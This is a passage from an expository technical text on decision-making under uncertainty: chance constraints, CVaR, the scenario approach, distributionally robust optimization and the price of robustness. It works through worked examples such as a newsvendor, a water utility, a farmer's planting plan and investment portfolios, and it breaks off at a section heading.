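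CVaR is also hard to estimate, because the worst 1% of 500 observations is only five. It also gives little protection against a wrong standard deviation. If the true value is 0.1, the margin of 1.33 still fails 9% of the time.

### Enforcing the constraint on a sample

*Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) describes the *scenario approach*, which needs no formula for the distribution. The planner draws $N$ independent cases and requires the decision to satisfy the constraints in all of them. If the constraints in each case are convex, the combined constraints are too.

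The guarantee is easiest to see with one decision. Suppose a planner stocks enough oil for the coldest of $N$ recorded winters. This stock will be too small more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the time only if all $N$ winters missed the coldest share $\varepsilon$ of the distribution, which has probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. With $d$ decision variables, at most $d$ of the sampled cases determine the solution, and removing any other case leaves it unchanged. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, used this fact to prove that

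$$P(\text{the failure probability exceeds }\varepsilon)\le\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom Ni\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

The right-hand side is the probability that fewer than $d$ of the $N$ cases fall in a region of probability $\varepsilon$. For some problems the bound is exact, so no general result can improve on it.

For ten variables, a 1% limit on failures and a chance of at most one in 100,000 that the sample is misleading, the planner needs 2,942 cases. Calafiore and Campi's earlier bound required 8,675. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give a simpler but larger sufficient number,

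$$N\ge\frac2\varepsilon\left(\ln\frac1\beta+d\right),$$

where $\beta$ is the permitted chance of a misleading sample. Since $\beta$ appears only inside a logarithm, making it tiny adds few cases. Reducing $\varepsilon$ or adding variables is more expensive.

The guarantee holds for any distribution, but the cases must come from the distribution that will apply when the decision is used. If the planner generates them from a model with a standard deviation of 0.05 and the true value is 0.1, the guarantee applies only to the model. Using real records avoids this problem, but there may not be enough of them. With ten variables and the same confidence, 285 records are enough only for a 10% limit, and the records must be independent.

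Nemirovski and Shapiro compared several methods on a simulated market with cash and 64 risky assets. The goal was to maximize the profit that the portfolio would reach with 95% probability. Their own method, the *Bernstein approximation*, replaces $\max(0,1+V/t)$ with $e^{V/t}$. This is looser than CVaR but easier to calculate when the errors are independent, because the average of the exponential then splits into a product.

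| Method | Profit to be reached with 95% probability | Failure rate in 10,000 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein approximation | 5.86% | 0.2% |
| Bernstein approximation, tuned | 6.89% | 4.3% |
| Scenario approach, 14,684 cases | 5.57% | 0.1% |
| Scenario approach, tuned to 550 cases | 6.74% | 4.0% |
| Robust optimization | 0% | – |

No portfolio could have done better than about 7.99%. Both methods were far too cautious at their theoretical settings, with failure rates well below the permitted 5%. Tuning means relaxing the method and checking the result by simulation until the failure rate is just within the limit. It recovered about half of the lost profit in each case, but it relies on the simulated distribution being right. The robust portfolio held only cash, because no risky asset guarantees a profit. (The sample size of 14,684 comes from an older bound, and Campi and Garatti's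 would require only about 1,900.)

### Small failures and disasters

A chance constraint limits the probability of failure but not its size. Suppose a city uses 500 megaliters of water a day, and its utility may fail to meet demand on at most 1% of days. Two plans each leave 20 megaliters to spare on 99.5% of days, so both satisfy the constraint, even if one falls much further short than the other on the remaining days.

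| | Annual cost | Shortfall on the other 0.5% of days | CVaR at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | $10.0 million | 5 megaliters | −7.5 |
| Plan B | $9.9 million | 500 megaliters | 240 |

Both plans satisfy the chance constraint, so the solver chooses plan B because it is $100,000 cheaper, and the city has no water on about two days a year. The solver would also choose plan B over a free plan that fell 5 megaliters short on 1.1% of days, because that plan would violate the constraint.

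Optimization makes such outcomes more likely. A solver that may ignore 1% of the scenarios cuts costs most by ignoring the ones that are most expensive to prepare for. These are often the scenarios in which a plan that doesn't account for them fails worst.

Engineers face the same problem when they judge structures by their failure probability. *On Buffered Failure Probability in Design and Optimization of Structures* (Rockafellar and Royset, 2010) compares two designs that carry a load of 100 and have an average strength of 150. Both have a failure probability of 0.0429%. The first design's strength is never below 98.4, so it never falls short of the load by more than 1.6. The second design's strength is normally distributed with no lower limit, and in more than half of its failures it falls short by more than 2.

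Their alternative, the *buffered failure probability*, is the share of cases, counted from the worst, over which the average shortfall is exactly zero. Limiting it to $\varepsilon$ is equivalent to requiring CVaR to be at most zero. By this measure, the bounded design is safer, but only slightly, at about 0.096% against 0.113%.

CVaR separates the two water plans much more clearly. The worst 1% of days are half shortfall days and half days with 20 megaliters to spare. Counting spare water as negative, the average shortfall over those days is −7.5 megaliters for plan A and 240 for plan B, so the utility has to choose plan A and pay the extra $100,000. CVaR would still allow a total loss of water on up to 0.038% of days, or about one day in seven years, if there were 20 megaliters to spare on all other days.

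Another response is to put a price on failure, as a two-stage stochastic program does. Plan B's expected shortfall is about 900 megaliters a year larger than plan A's, so plan A is better if a missing megaliter costs the city more than about $110. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, a 1981 critique, compared the two approaches and concluded that chance constraints are seriously deficient as a modeling technique. Its objection is strongest where a shortfall has a known price. A utility that cannot put a price on a day without water may still find it easier to justify a limit on the probability of failure, provided that the utility also limits the size of failures.

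### Requiring the limit to hold under many distributions

CVaR accounts for the size of failures but still relies on a single distribution. A planner who doubts that distribution can require the chance constraint to hold for every distribution in an ambiguity set. Kuhn and colleagues trace early work on such constraints to El Ghaoui, Oks and Oustry in 2003 and to Calafiore and El Ghaoui in 2006.

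Suppose the planner trusts only the mean and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the total. Let $S$ be the total error, with mean zero, and let $t$ be the margin. For any $u\ge0$,

$$P(S>t)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}(S+u)^2}{(t+u)^2}=\frac{\sigma^2+u^2}{(t+u)^2}.$$

The bound is smallest at $u=\sigma^2/t$, where it equals $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+t^2)$. Keeping this below $\varepsilon$ requires a margin of

$$t=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}.$$

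For a 1% limit the multiplier is 9.95 instead of 2.33. In the example with 100 coefficients, the margin rises to 4.97.

| Requirement at the 1% level | Margin | Highest failure rate for any distribution with the assumed mean and standard deviation | Failure rate if errors are normal but the standard deviation is twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint, normal errors | 1.16 | 16% | 12% |
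| CVaR, normal errors | 1.33 | 12% | 9% |
| Chance constraint, all such distributions | 4.97 | 1% | below 0.0001% |

The largest margin is more than four times the smallest. It guards against a distribution in which the total error is about 5 in 1% of cases and slightly negative in the rest. A sum of 100 independent errors would never behave like that, but the mean and standard deviation alone don't rule it out. The guarantee still depends on those two numbers, so if the standard deviation might be twice as large, a full guarantee requires twice the margin.

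The requirement also limits the size of failures, because large failures increase the variance. Plan A satisfies it, since its margin of 17.5 megaliters fits within its average spare capacity of 19.9, but plan B fails because it would need a margin of 365. For a single constraint and a set defined by means and covariances, the requirement is equivalent to keeping CVaR at or below zero under every distribution in the set. Chen and colleagues report that a similar equivalence holds for joint constraints if the modeler scales the individual constraints optimally, but finding the best scaling is a nonconvex problem.

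The more distributions the set contains, the closer the chance constraint comes to robust optimization. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski note that if the set of distributions includes every distribution on an uncertainty set, the result is the robust counterpart. For each parameter value in the uncertainty set, one of these distributions gives that value a probability of one, so the decision must satisfy the constraint for every value, whatever failure rate below 100% the planner accepts.

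## Distributionally robust optimization: protection against a wrong distribution

The farmer's stochastic plan relied on good, average and bad years being equally likely. A planner who doubts such an assumption can apply the idea from the end of the previous section to the average cost itself. *Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) replaces the single distribution with an ambiguity set $\mathcal P$ and picks the decision with the best expected result under the worst distribution in it:

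$$\min_x\;\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\;\mathbb{E}_P\,z(x,\xi).$$

The inner maximum is the reported cost of $x$. The true average cost cannot exceed it if the true distribution belongs to the set.

### From one distribution to all of them

DRO reduces to stochastic programming when the ambiguity set contains a single distribution and, as Kuhn and colleagues note, to robust optimization when it contains every distribution on an uncertainty set. In the second case, as with chance constraints, one of the distributions puts all its probability on the worst outcome, so the worst average cost equals the cost of that outcome.

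Most ambiguity sets in use lie between these extremes. Suppose the farmer considers the three kinds of year about equally likely, but allows that up to 10 percentage points of probability may be assigned to the wrong kind of year (a *total variation* distance of 0.1). For a plan that earns most in good years and least in bad ones, the worst distribution is the one with all 10 points shifted from good years to bad ones.

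| Distributions in the set | Wheat, corn, beets (acres) | Guaranteed mean profit | Mean profit if the years are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities only | 170, 80, 250 | $108,390 | $108,390 |
| Up to 10 points moved | 100, 100, 300 | $98,080 | $107,100 |
| All distributions | 100, 25, 375 | $59,950 | $86,600 |

With ten points moved, the stochastic plan would earn $96,572 on average. The plan in the middle row would earn about $1,500 more in that case, but $1,290 less if the farmer's original probabilities are right. It has more corn than either of the other two plans, so it isn't a blend of them.

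Economists have studied the attitude behind this choice. In a 1961 thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, many people prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls rather than on one with an unknown mixture. Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 decision rule, which maximizes expected utility under the worst distribution, accommodates this *ambiguity aversion*. Kuhn and colleagues treat the rule as a theoretical basis for DRO. However, experimental evidence that people are averse to ambiguity does little to establish that they should be.

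### Fixed moments and Scarf's newsvendor

A *moment* set contains every distribution with given averages of certain quantities, most often a given mean and variance. Herbert Scarf used one in 1958 in *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem*. Suppose that a vendor buys an item for 6, sells it for 10 and has no use for unsold stock. Demand $D$ has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, but the vendor doesn't know the shape of its distribution. An order of $q$ units earns, on average,

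$$10\,\bigl(100-\mathbb{E}\max(0,D-q)\bigr)-6q,$$

so the only unknown is the average unmet demand. Write $\mu$ for the mean and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation. Since $\max(0,D-q)$ is half of $|D-q|+(D-q)$, and a mean absolute value is at most the root of the mean square,

$$\mathbb{E}\max(0,D-q)\;\le\;\tfrac12\Bigl(\sqrt{\sigma^2+(q-\mu)^2}-(q-\mu)\Bigr).$$

The two sides are equal if demand is always the same distance from $q$, which means that it takes only two values. With $c$ for the unit cost, $p$ for the price and $\eta=1-c/p$, the order with the highest guaranteed profit is

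$$q^*=\mu+\frac{\sigma}{2}\cdot\frac{2\eta-1}{\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}}.$$

Here $\eta$ is 0.4 and the robust order is about 94, slightly more than the best order of about 92 for normally distributed demand. In the worst distribution for the robust order, demand is 63 with probability 40% and 124 with probability 60%. The possible shortage is then as large as the possible surplus, so being cautious doesn't mean placing a small order.

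Both orders earn about 284 on average if demand is normal, and each earns about 253 on average under its own worst distribution. But the vendor who assumes normal demand forecasts 284, while the robust vendor forecasts 253.

Which order is larger depends on the unit cost. At a unit cost of 4, the robust order is 106 and the normal one 108. At a unit cost of 0.10, a missed sale is so expensive that the robust order rises to 248 and the normal one to 170. *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) states the general rule that the robust order is larger than mean demand if a sale earns more than an unsold unit loses, and smaller if it earns less.

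Sometimes the robust vendor orders nothing. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, give the condition for demand that cannot be negative:

$$\eta<\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\mu^2}.$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 8.3%, so the vendor orders nothing if the unit cost exceeds 9.17. The worst distribution is then a demand of zero with probability 8.3% and of 109 otherwise. Each unit then sells with probability 91.7% and brings in 9.17 on average. At a unit cost of 9.30, a vendor who assumes normal demand would still order 56 units and expect a profit of about 30. If the standard deviation is as large as the mean, the robust vendor orders nothing unless the price is at least twice the cost.

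Critics object that the method guards against an unrealistic distribution, since no real demand takes only two values. Das and colleagues reply that the order itself is what matters. Scarf's order is also optimal for a continuous distribution, a Student's t-distribution with two degrees of freedom in which the low values are set to zero. Its tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite. In their experiments, Das and colleagues mixed a small amount of heavy-tailed demand into an exponential or lognormal distribution. At high values of $\eta$, the robust order then did better than the order that was optimal for the unmixed distribution. This is a good argument for Scarf's rule where missed sales are very costly and the tail is uncertain, but it has little bearing on the vendor who orders nothing.

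For other moment sets, the inner problem is a linear program that chooses a probability for every possible outcome. It has infinitely many variables but only one constraint per moment, plus one that makes the probabilities add up to one. An ordinary linear program has an optimal solution with no more nonzero variables than constraints. Similarly, Kuhn and colleagues explain that with $m$ moments, some worst distribution has at most $m+1$ outcomes, provided that a worst distribution exists. Solvers usually work on the dual problem, which has one variable per constraint. The dual is often manageable for means and covariances, but NP-hard in general for higher moments.

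A moment set protects against a wrong shape, but it rules out every distribution with a different mean or variance, and those two numbers are estimates. Delage and Ye therefore proposed a set in 2010 that lets the mean and the covariances vary within limits derived from the data. A moment set also ignores everything in the data except the mean and variance. If demand is normal, the robust vendor will report 253 instead of 284 even after a million days of sales.

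### Reweighting the data

Other ambiguity sets contain the distributions close to a reference distribution, which is usually the record of past outcomes with equal weights. Planners can shrink such a set as the record grows. Let $\hat p_i$ be the reference probability of outcome $i$ and $p_i$ its probability under another distribution. A *divergence* measures the difference by

$$D(p,\hat p)=\sum_i\hat p_i\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{p_i}{\hat p_i}\right),$$

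where $\varphi$ is a convex function with $\varphi(1)=0$. The choice $\varphi(s)=(s-1)^2$ gives the $\chi^2$-divergence, and $\varphi(s)=s\ln s-s+1$ gives the *Kullback–Leibler* divergence. A divergence ball of radius $r$ contains every distribution with $D(p,\hat p)\le r$.

With either of these divergences, the ball contains only reweighted versions of the record. It allows for a bad year to be more common than it has been, but not for a kind of year that the farmer has never seen. The inner problem is a convex program with one variable per recorded outcome, and its dual has just two variables. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, one of the two has an explicit solution, which leaves

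$$\max_{P}\,\mathbb{E}_P\,z=\min_{\lambda>0}\;\Bigl\{\lambda r+\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\,e^{z/\lambda}\Bigr\}.$$

The second term is the insurer's entropic risk from the section on sampling, with $\alpha=1/\lambda$. Conditional value-at-risk is also a worst-case average, because the average cost over the worst 5% of cases is the highest average cost under any distribution that multiplies each original probability by at most 20.

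A small divergence ball has the same effect as a penalty on variability. Write $p_i=\hat p_i(1+\delta_i)$, so that $\delta_i$ is the relative change in the weight of outcome $i$. The changes average zero, because both sets of probabilities add up to one, and in a $\chi^2$ ball their squares average at most $r$. Let $z_i$ be the cost in outcome $i$, and let $\bar z$ and $s$ be the mean and the standard deviation of the cost under the reference distribution. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

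$$\sum_i p_iz_i=\bar z+\sum_i\hat p_i\,\delta_i\,(z_i-\bar z)\;\le\;\bar z+\sqrt r\,s.$$

The two sides are equal if each $\delta_i$ is proportional to $z_i-\bar z$, which is possible as long as no probability becomes negative. For a small Kullback–Leibler ball, the penalty is approximately $\sqrt{2r}\,s$.

Adding a penalty to an objective to discourage extreme solutions is called *regularization*, a standard technique in machine learning. Here the penalty can change which plan is best because its size depends on the plan. The farmer's profit has a standard deviation of about $48,300 under the stochastic plan and $38,800 under the average-yield plan. With a radius of 0.04, the penalty is a fifth of the standard deviation, so the guaranteed mean profit is $98,740 for the stochastic plan and $99,490 for the average-yield plan. The average-yield plan is now better, although its mean profit is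 $1,150 lower if the years are equally likely. For the stochastic plan, the worst distribution in this ball raises the probability of a bad year from 33% to about 42%.

### Moving the data

Continuous quantities, such as returns or temperatures, almost never repeat exactly, so reweighting past observations is a poor description of what might happen next. A *Wasserstein* ball instead allows the observed values to move. If each observation is a pile of sand, the Wasserstein distance from the record to another distribution is the least work needed to reshape the piles into that distribution, where work is the amount of sand times the distance it travels. A ball of radius $r$ contains every distribution that takes at most $r$ units of work to reach.

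The ball therefore contains outcomes near the recorded ones, and also a small probability of outcomes far away. It rules out moving much probability a long way. Let $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_n$ be the observations and $\|\cdot\|$ the distance. By duality, the inner problem equals

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\Bigl\{\lambda r+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\xi}\,\bigl[z(x,\xi)-\lambda\|\xi-\xi_i\|\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving probability, and the probability at each observation moves to the outcome where the cost minus this penalty is highest. If the cost is the maximum of several functions concave in $\xi$, the problem becomes a finite convex program under mild conditions on the distance and on the possible outcomes. Its size grows with the number of observations.

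Suppose the cost is linear, $z(x,\xi)=x^T\xi$, the distance is the ordinary straight-line one, and $\xi$ can take any value. Moving an observation by one unit changes the cost by at most $\|x\|$, the length of the decision vector. Setting $\lambda=\|x\|$ makes every move unprofitable, so the worst average cost is at most

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x^T\xi_i+r\,\|x\|.$$

Shifting every observation by $r$ in the direction of $x$ reaches this bound, so the bound is exact. Protecting against every distribution in the Wasserstein ball is therefore equivalent to adding a penalty on the size of the decision vector. Kuhn and colleagues report that the same equivalence holds for logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and for many other linear prediction models. This equivalence gives a reason for a type of penalty that statisticians had long used because it worked.

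In a portfolio, the vector $x$ contains the share of money in each asset. Its length is 1 if all the money is in one asset and 0.32 if it is divided equally among ten. With a radius of two percentage points, the guaranteed return is 2 points below the sample average for the single asset but only 0.63 points below it for the equal division. Equal division gives the shortest vector, so a very large radius makes it optimal. Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal proved a result of this kind in 2012.

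The penalty does not always affect the decision. In the newsvendor problem, the worst distribution in a small Wasserstein ball can have $r$ fewer customers on average, and each lost sale costs the vendor the full price of 10. The guaranteed profit therefore falls by the same amount, $10r$, for all orders near the best one, so the best order is exactly the one that sample average approximation (SAA) would choose.

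### A guarantee on disappointment

If the ball is large enough to contain the true distribution with a probability of at least 95%, then with at least the same probability the true cost of the chosen decision is no higher than its reported cost, which is its worst-case cost over the ball. Whenever the ball contains the true distribution, the worst-case cost of every decision is at least its true cost, so the bound holds for the chosen decision no matter how the solver picks it. SAA has no such guarantee, because the solver tends to pick decisions whose sample cost is too low.

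The guarantee limits disappointment but not regret. A planner could satisfy it by reporting an absurdly high cost, so a useful criterion must also keep the estimate low. Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, made this criterion precise for problems with finitely many possible outcomes. They considered every continuous rule for turning the observed frequencies into a cost estimate. A rule qualifies if the probability that the true cost exceeds the estimate falls at least as fast as $e^{-rn}$, whatever the true distribution. They use "disappointment" for this probability, not for the size of the shortfall. The sample average fails badly because the probability typically approaches one half, even for a decision chosen without the data.

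Among the rules that qualify, Van Parys and colleagues looked for the one with the lowest estimate for every decision and every record. It need not have existed, because one rule might have been lower for some records and another for others. But they proved that it does exist and that it is a form of DRO. The estimate is the worst expected cost over all distributions $P$ with

$$I(\hat P,P)=\sum_i\hat p_i\ln\frac{\hat p_i}{p_i}\le r.$$

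This rule qualifies because its estimate can be too low only if $I(\hat P,P)$ exceeds $r$ for the true distribution $P$. By Sanov's theorem, a classical result on the probability of unusual samples, the probability of this falls like $e^{-rn}$. Suppose that another rule gives a lower estimate for some record. Then some distribution whose divergence from that record is less than $r$ has a true cost above the lower estimate. Under this distribution, similar records occur with a probability that falls more slowly than $e^{-rn}$, and the estimate is too low for each of them, so the other rule doesn't qualify. Van Parys and colleagues extend the result to the cost of the decision that the solver picks.

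The sum $I(\hat P,P)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the two distributions swapped, which matters when the record is short. Suppose the farmer has seen only one good year and one average year. The usual Kullback–Leibler ball, however large its radius, contains no distribution that gives a bad year a positive probability. The swapped version with a radius of 0.1 contains distributions in which a bad year has a probability of up to $1-e^{-0.1}$, or 9.5%.

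"Optimal" has a narrow meaning here. The criterion concerns how fast a probability falls as the record grows without limit, and it ranks rules by how low their reported costs are, not by the true costs of the resulting decisions. For a fixed rate $r$, the ball doesn't shrink as the record grows, so the reported cost stays about $\sqrt{2r}$ standard deviations above the sample average.

The guarantee for a finite record is also loose. With $k$ possible outcomes, Van Parys and colleagues show that the probability of an estimate that is too low is at most $(n+1)^k e^{-rn}$. For three kinds of year and 100 years on record, reducing this bound to 1% requires a radius $r$ of 0.18, which gives a penalty of roughly 0.6 standard deviations. For a single decision chosen without the data, the normal approximation suggests that a penalty of 0.23 standard deviations would be enough.

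### How large the ball should be

For a Wasserstein ball, the textbook approach is to make the radius large enough to contain the true distribution. With $d$ uncertain quantities, where $d$ is at least three, Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, quote a bound on the probability that the true distribution lies outside:

$$P(\text{distance}>r)\le C e^{-c\,n\,r^d}\quad\text{for } r\le1,$$

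where $C$ and $c$ depend on the true distribution and on $d$. Keeping the right-hand side constant requires a radius proportional to $n^{-1/d}$. Halving the radius therefore takes eight times as many observations with three quantities, and 1,024 times as many with ten.

A better bound would not help much, because continuous data in many dimensions really are that far from their distribution. An example is ten independent quantities, each uniform between 0 and 1, where the distance between two outcomes is the largest difference in any one quantity. Cubes of half-width $h$ around $n$ observations fill at most a fraction $n(2h)^{10}$ of the space. With 1,000 observations, a new outcome is therefore on average at least 0.22 from the nearest one, so the Wasserstein distance is also at least 0.22. With a million observations, it is still at least 0.11.

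A ball of radius 0.22 contains distributions in which the average of a quantity is 0.28 instead of 0.5, but the average of 1,000 observations is typically off by only 0.009. If the costs are linear, only the averages matter, and the ball's radius is more than 20 times the typical error. The ball is this large because it protects against every difference between the observed and true distributions, including the many that hardly affect the cost of any decision.

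Divergence balls have the opposite problem. A ball of reweighted observations never contains a continuous distribution, whatever its radius, so the coverage argument can't be used. Liu and colleagues also found a case with a continuous cost function in which the Kullback–Leibler rule's guarantee doesn't hold for all decisions at once. To fix this, they combine the two ideas by letting the observations move slightly before reweighting them. They prove that this smoothed ball restores the guarantee with few conditions on the cost function, and that its reported cost is nearly the lowest possible for the required rate.

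Another approach sizes the ball so that the penalty covers the likely error in the cost, without requiring the ball to contain the true distribution. For a single decision, the sample average has a standard error of $s/\sqrt n$. A $\chi^2$ ball of radius $r$ adds a penalty of $\sqrt r\,s$, so a radius of $2.7/n$ adds 1.645 standard errors, enough for about 95% confidence. The penalty shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ regardless of the number of uncertain quantities. But the solver compares many decisions, and the worst error among them grows with the range of decisions it can choose from. Liu and colleagues point out that this approach therefore needs limits on the complexity of the cost functions, just as SAA does.

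A planner with such limits could add the same safety margin to every SAA estimate, which would restore a guarantee without changing the decision. Liu and colleagues object that the known bounds for such margins can be loose and depend on a measure of complexity that is hard to calculate. A divergence ball instead gives a larger margin to decisions with more variable outcomes, so it can lead to a different choice.

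Many planners care more about the true cost of the decision than about a guarantee, and they treat the radius as a setting to tune. They need held-out data or a corrected estimate to choose it, as with the investor's portfolio in the section on sampling. The radius they choose may be far smaller than the theoretical one, but the reported worst-case cost is then no longer a bound that holds with a known probability.

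Like the scenario approach, these statistical radii rely on independent observations from a distribution that doesn't change. A radius of $2.7/n$ becomes tiny after a century of harvests, even if the climate is changing. A planner can estimate the likely sampling error from the data, but one who expects the distribution to shift has to judge how far it might move and enlarge the ball to match.

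## The price of robustness and what determines it

A larger uncertainty set protects against more errors but leaves fewer feasible decisions, so the best remaining decision usually has a worse nominal value. Bertsimas and Sim called this loss the *price of robustness* in the title of their 2004 paper on the budget set. It is usually expressed as a percentage of the nominal solution's value. Bertsimas and Sim calculated it for a series of budgets, so that a planner can see how much nominal value each increase in protection gives up.

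### A knapsack and PILOT4

In the first example from "The Price of Robustness", a solver fills a knapsack from 200 items to maximize total value while keeping the weight within a limit of 4,000. Each item weighs between 20 and 29 units, and each weight may be wrong by up to 10%. Full protection means treating every item as 10% heavier, which in effect removes 9.1% of the capacity. The value falls by only 5.5%, because the solver leaves out the items that are worth least for their weight. If the planner accepts a bound of 0.57% on the probability of exceeding the limit, the solution guards against about 37 errors at once and the value falls by 1.54%. With a bound of 45%, it falls by 0.13%.

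Two studies report very different prices of robustness for PILOT4, the fragile linear program from the first section. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski report a price below 1% for every NETLIB problem, including PILOT4, with errors of 0.1%. Bertsimas and Sim protected PILOT4 against errors of 2%. The price was 7.11% for full protection and still 3.68% when the bound on each constraint's probability of violation was one half.

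The gap between the two studies is about what we would expect from the difference in the size of their errors. If the price of robustness were proportional to error size, 7.11% at 2% errors would correspond to about 0.36% at 0.1% errors.

A 50% guarantee worsens the objective half as much as full protection does. The size of the errors doesn't explain this, and Bertsimas and Sim attribute it to the small number of uncertain coefficients, at most 29 in any constraint. Their sharper bound on the probability of violation equals one half when the budget is 1, so even the weakest of these plans guards against the most harmful error in every constraint. In constraint 372, that error can do 51% of the worst-case harm, because one term supplies 53,661 of the 104,935 units that are subject to error at the nominal solution. In the knapsack, a single error can do less than 1%.

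### Margins and shadow prices

The *shadow price* of a constraint is the extra cost of tightening it by one unit. If the errors are small and the shadow prices are unique, the cost of protection is approximately

$$\sum_i \lambda_i m_i,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the shadow price of constraint $i$ and $m_i$ is the margin that the uncertainty set requires at the nominal solution. Protection is therefore cheap if either the margins or the shadow prices are small.

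The diet problem shows both factors. Any extra calories in the cheapest menu have to come from corn, at 0.25 cents each. If each of the ten servings of bread might supply one calorie less than its label states, the menu needs a margin of 10 calories, which costs 2.5 cents, or 0.8% of the total. The vitamin A requirement has a shadow price of zero because the menu exceeds it, so protecting it against a small error costs nothing.

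### What makes protection cheap

Shadow prices are low when many other decisions are nearly as good as the nominal one. Kilb, Bienstock and Newman (2026) make this point about disaster relief in *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization*. Protecting deliveries against a blocked road costs little where another road of similar length exists, but a lot where the only alternative is a long detour.

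Charging electric buses is an extreme case. Widmer, Pinter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Electric Bus Depot Charging*, planned a day's charging for four Swiss depots with 7 to 35 buses. Guarding against trips that use up to 10% more energy than expected raised the electricity cost by less than 0.1%. The plan allows for every trip using 10% more at once, so it doesn't rely on independent errors. It is cheap because many trips leave the battery with charge to spare, and because small changes in the charging schedule are enough for the rest. (The 0.1% doesn't include the extra electricity that the buses would need if they really used 10% more.)

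Being able to adjust a decision later also lowers the price of robustness. The bus operator doesn't need a margin for trips that use less energy than expected, because the chargers can deliver less. In the earlier example of the two depots, waiting halved the stock the planner needed.

Many independent errors largely cancel, so a small margin is enough. In the earlier example with 100 coefficients, a 1% violation bound required 24% of the margin needed for full protection. With 29 coefficients, it would require 47%. With only seven independent errors, each equally likely to help or hurt, all seven are harmful in one case out of 128, so a 1% guarantee requires nearly full protection.

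Several of these conditions hold in the power system that Forghani, Reichenberg and colleagues (2026) modeled for Germany and its neighbors in *A Robust Optimization Framework for Energy System Capacity Expansion under Line Outage*. They chose power plants, hydrogen storage and transmission lines so that the system would work even when lines fail. This protection raised investment and fixed maintenance costs by 0.1% in the mildest of three cases and 1.3% in the most severe. The robust plan mostly changed the type and location of the equipment. In the most severe case, for example, it has fuel cells at all 25 places in the network instead of five, and more of its wind power is close to the main centers of demand.

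Some of these conditions are also more favorable in the model than in practice. In the model, lines fail independently, so no storm brings down several at once. After each set of failures, the model reschedules the whole year's operation as if the operator knew in advance when every outage would begin and end.

### What makes it expensive

Errors with a common cause require larger margins, as the example with 100 coefficients showed, and tight constraints make those margins more expensive. Suppose the calorie counts in the diet problem could all be too high or too low by the same percentage. The menu must supply at least 2,000 calories if the true counts are lower, but no more than 2,250 if they are higher. Protecting against errors of 1% raises the cost by 1.6%, and protecting against errors of 5% raises it by 8.4%. If the errors can reach 6%, no menu satisfies both limits.

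An uncertainty set that is too large can leave a problem with no feasible solution, even when the constraints are easy to satisfy for every value that can actually occur. *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* (2026) schedules solar panels and a battery for a Japanese household when the amount of sunshine is uncertain. A large ellipsoid around the average includes negative amounts of sunshine, for which no schedule satisfies the constraints. Using a set that contains only positive values fixes this.

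Rules of thumb can also protect against far more than necessary. Forghani and colleagues compared their robust plan with a common rule that requires each region to have reliable capacity of at least 110% of its peak demand, as if it were cut off from the network. In the severe case, this rule prevented almost all power shortages but raised the average cost by 4.7% compared with the unprotected plan. The robust plan prevented slightly more of the shortages and raised the average cost by at most 0.2%.

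Poss (2013), in *Robust combinatorial optimization with cost uncertainty*, identifies a less obvious source of oversized sets. Suppose that a planner wants the fastest route through a network of 1,000 roads with uncertain travel times. With the simpler bound, a 1% limit on the risk of exceeding the guaranteed time requires a budget of

$$\sqrt{2\ln 100\times 1000}\approx 96.$$

But a route that uses 30 roads can have at most 30 delays, so a budget of 96 protects it against all of them at once. This makes the plan as conservative as possible, even though the planner didn't ask for full protection. Counting only the roads on the route gives a budget of $\sqrt{2\ln 100\times 30}\approx 17$.

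Poss therefore lets the budget depend on the number of uncertain items that the solution uses, which preserves the probability guarantee. In tests on shortest paths and network design, the variable budget lowered the guaranteed cost by amounts ranging from less than 1% to 40%. In an earlier test on knapsack problems, it reduced the price of robustness by 18% on average.

### A sudden change of plan

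A small increase in protection can change the decision a lot, as Bertsimas and Sim's portfolio experiment shows. An investor divides money among 150 assets, numbered so that the average return rises from 15.03% for asset 1 to 20% for asset 150. The possible error also rises, from 2.4 percentage points to 29. The investor wants the highest guaranteed return for a given budget $\Gamma$.

| Budget | Portfolio | Average return | Guaranteed return |
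|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | asset 150 only | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 17 | all 150 assets | 16.8% | 15.0% |
| 40 | all 150 assets | 16.8% | 12.7% |
| 41 or more | asset 1 only | 15.0% | 12.7% |

Between budgets of 17 and 40, the portfolio doesn't change. It holds less of the riskier assets, so that an error in any one asset's return can reduce the portfolio's return by the same amount. Each extra unit of budget lowers the guaranteed return by about 0.1 percentage points. Just above 40, this portfolio's guaranteed return falls below the lowest possible return on asset 1, so the optimal portfolio holds only asset 1. The switch hardly changes the guaranteed return, but it lowers the average return by 1.7 percentage points.

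Switching from the diversified portfolio to asset 1 is a poor choice if the errors are independent. For example, if each asset's return is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom of its range, the diversified portfolio returns 12.7% or less in under 0.1% of cases, whereas asset 1 returns 12.7% half the time. In a linear program, the best solution can jump from one corner of the feasible region to a distant one, and the guaranteed value does not show when this happens. A planner should therefore compare the solutions themselves at several levels of protection.

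### Three quantities called the price

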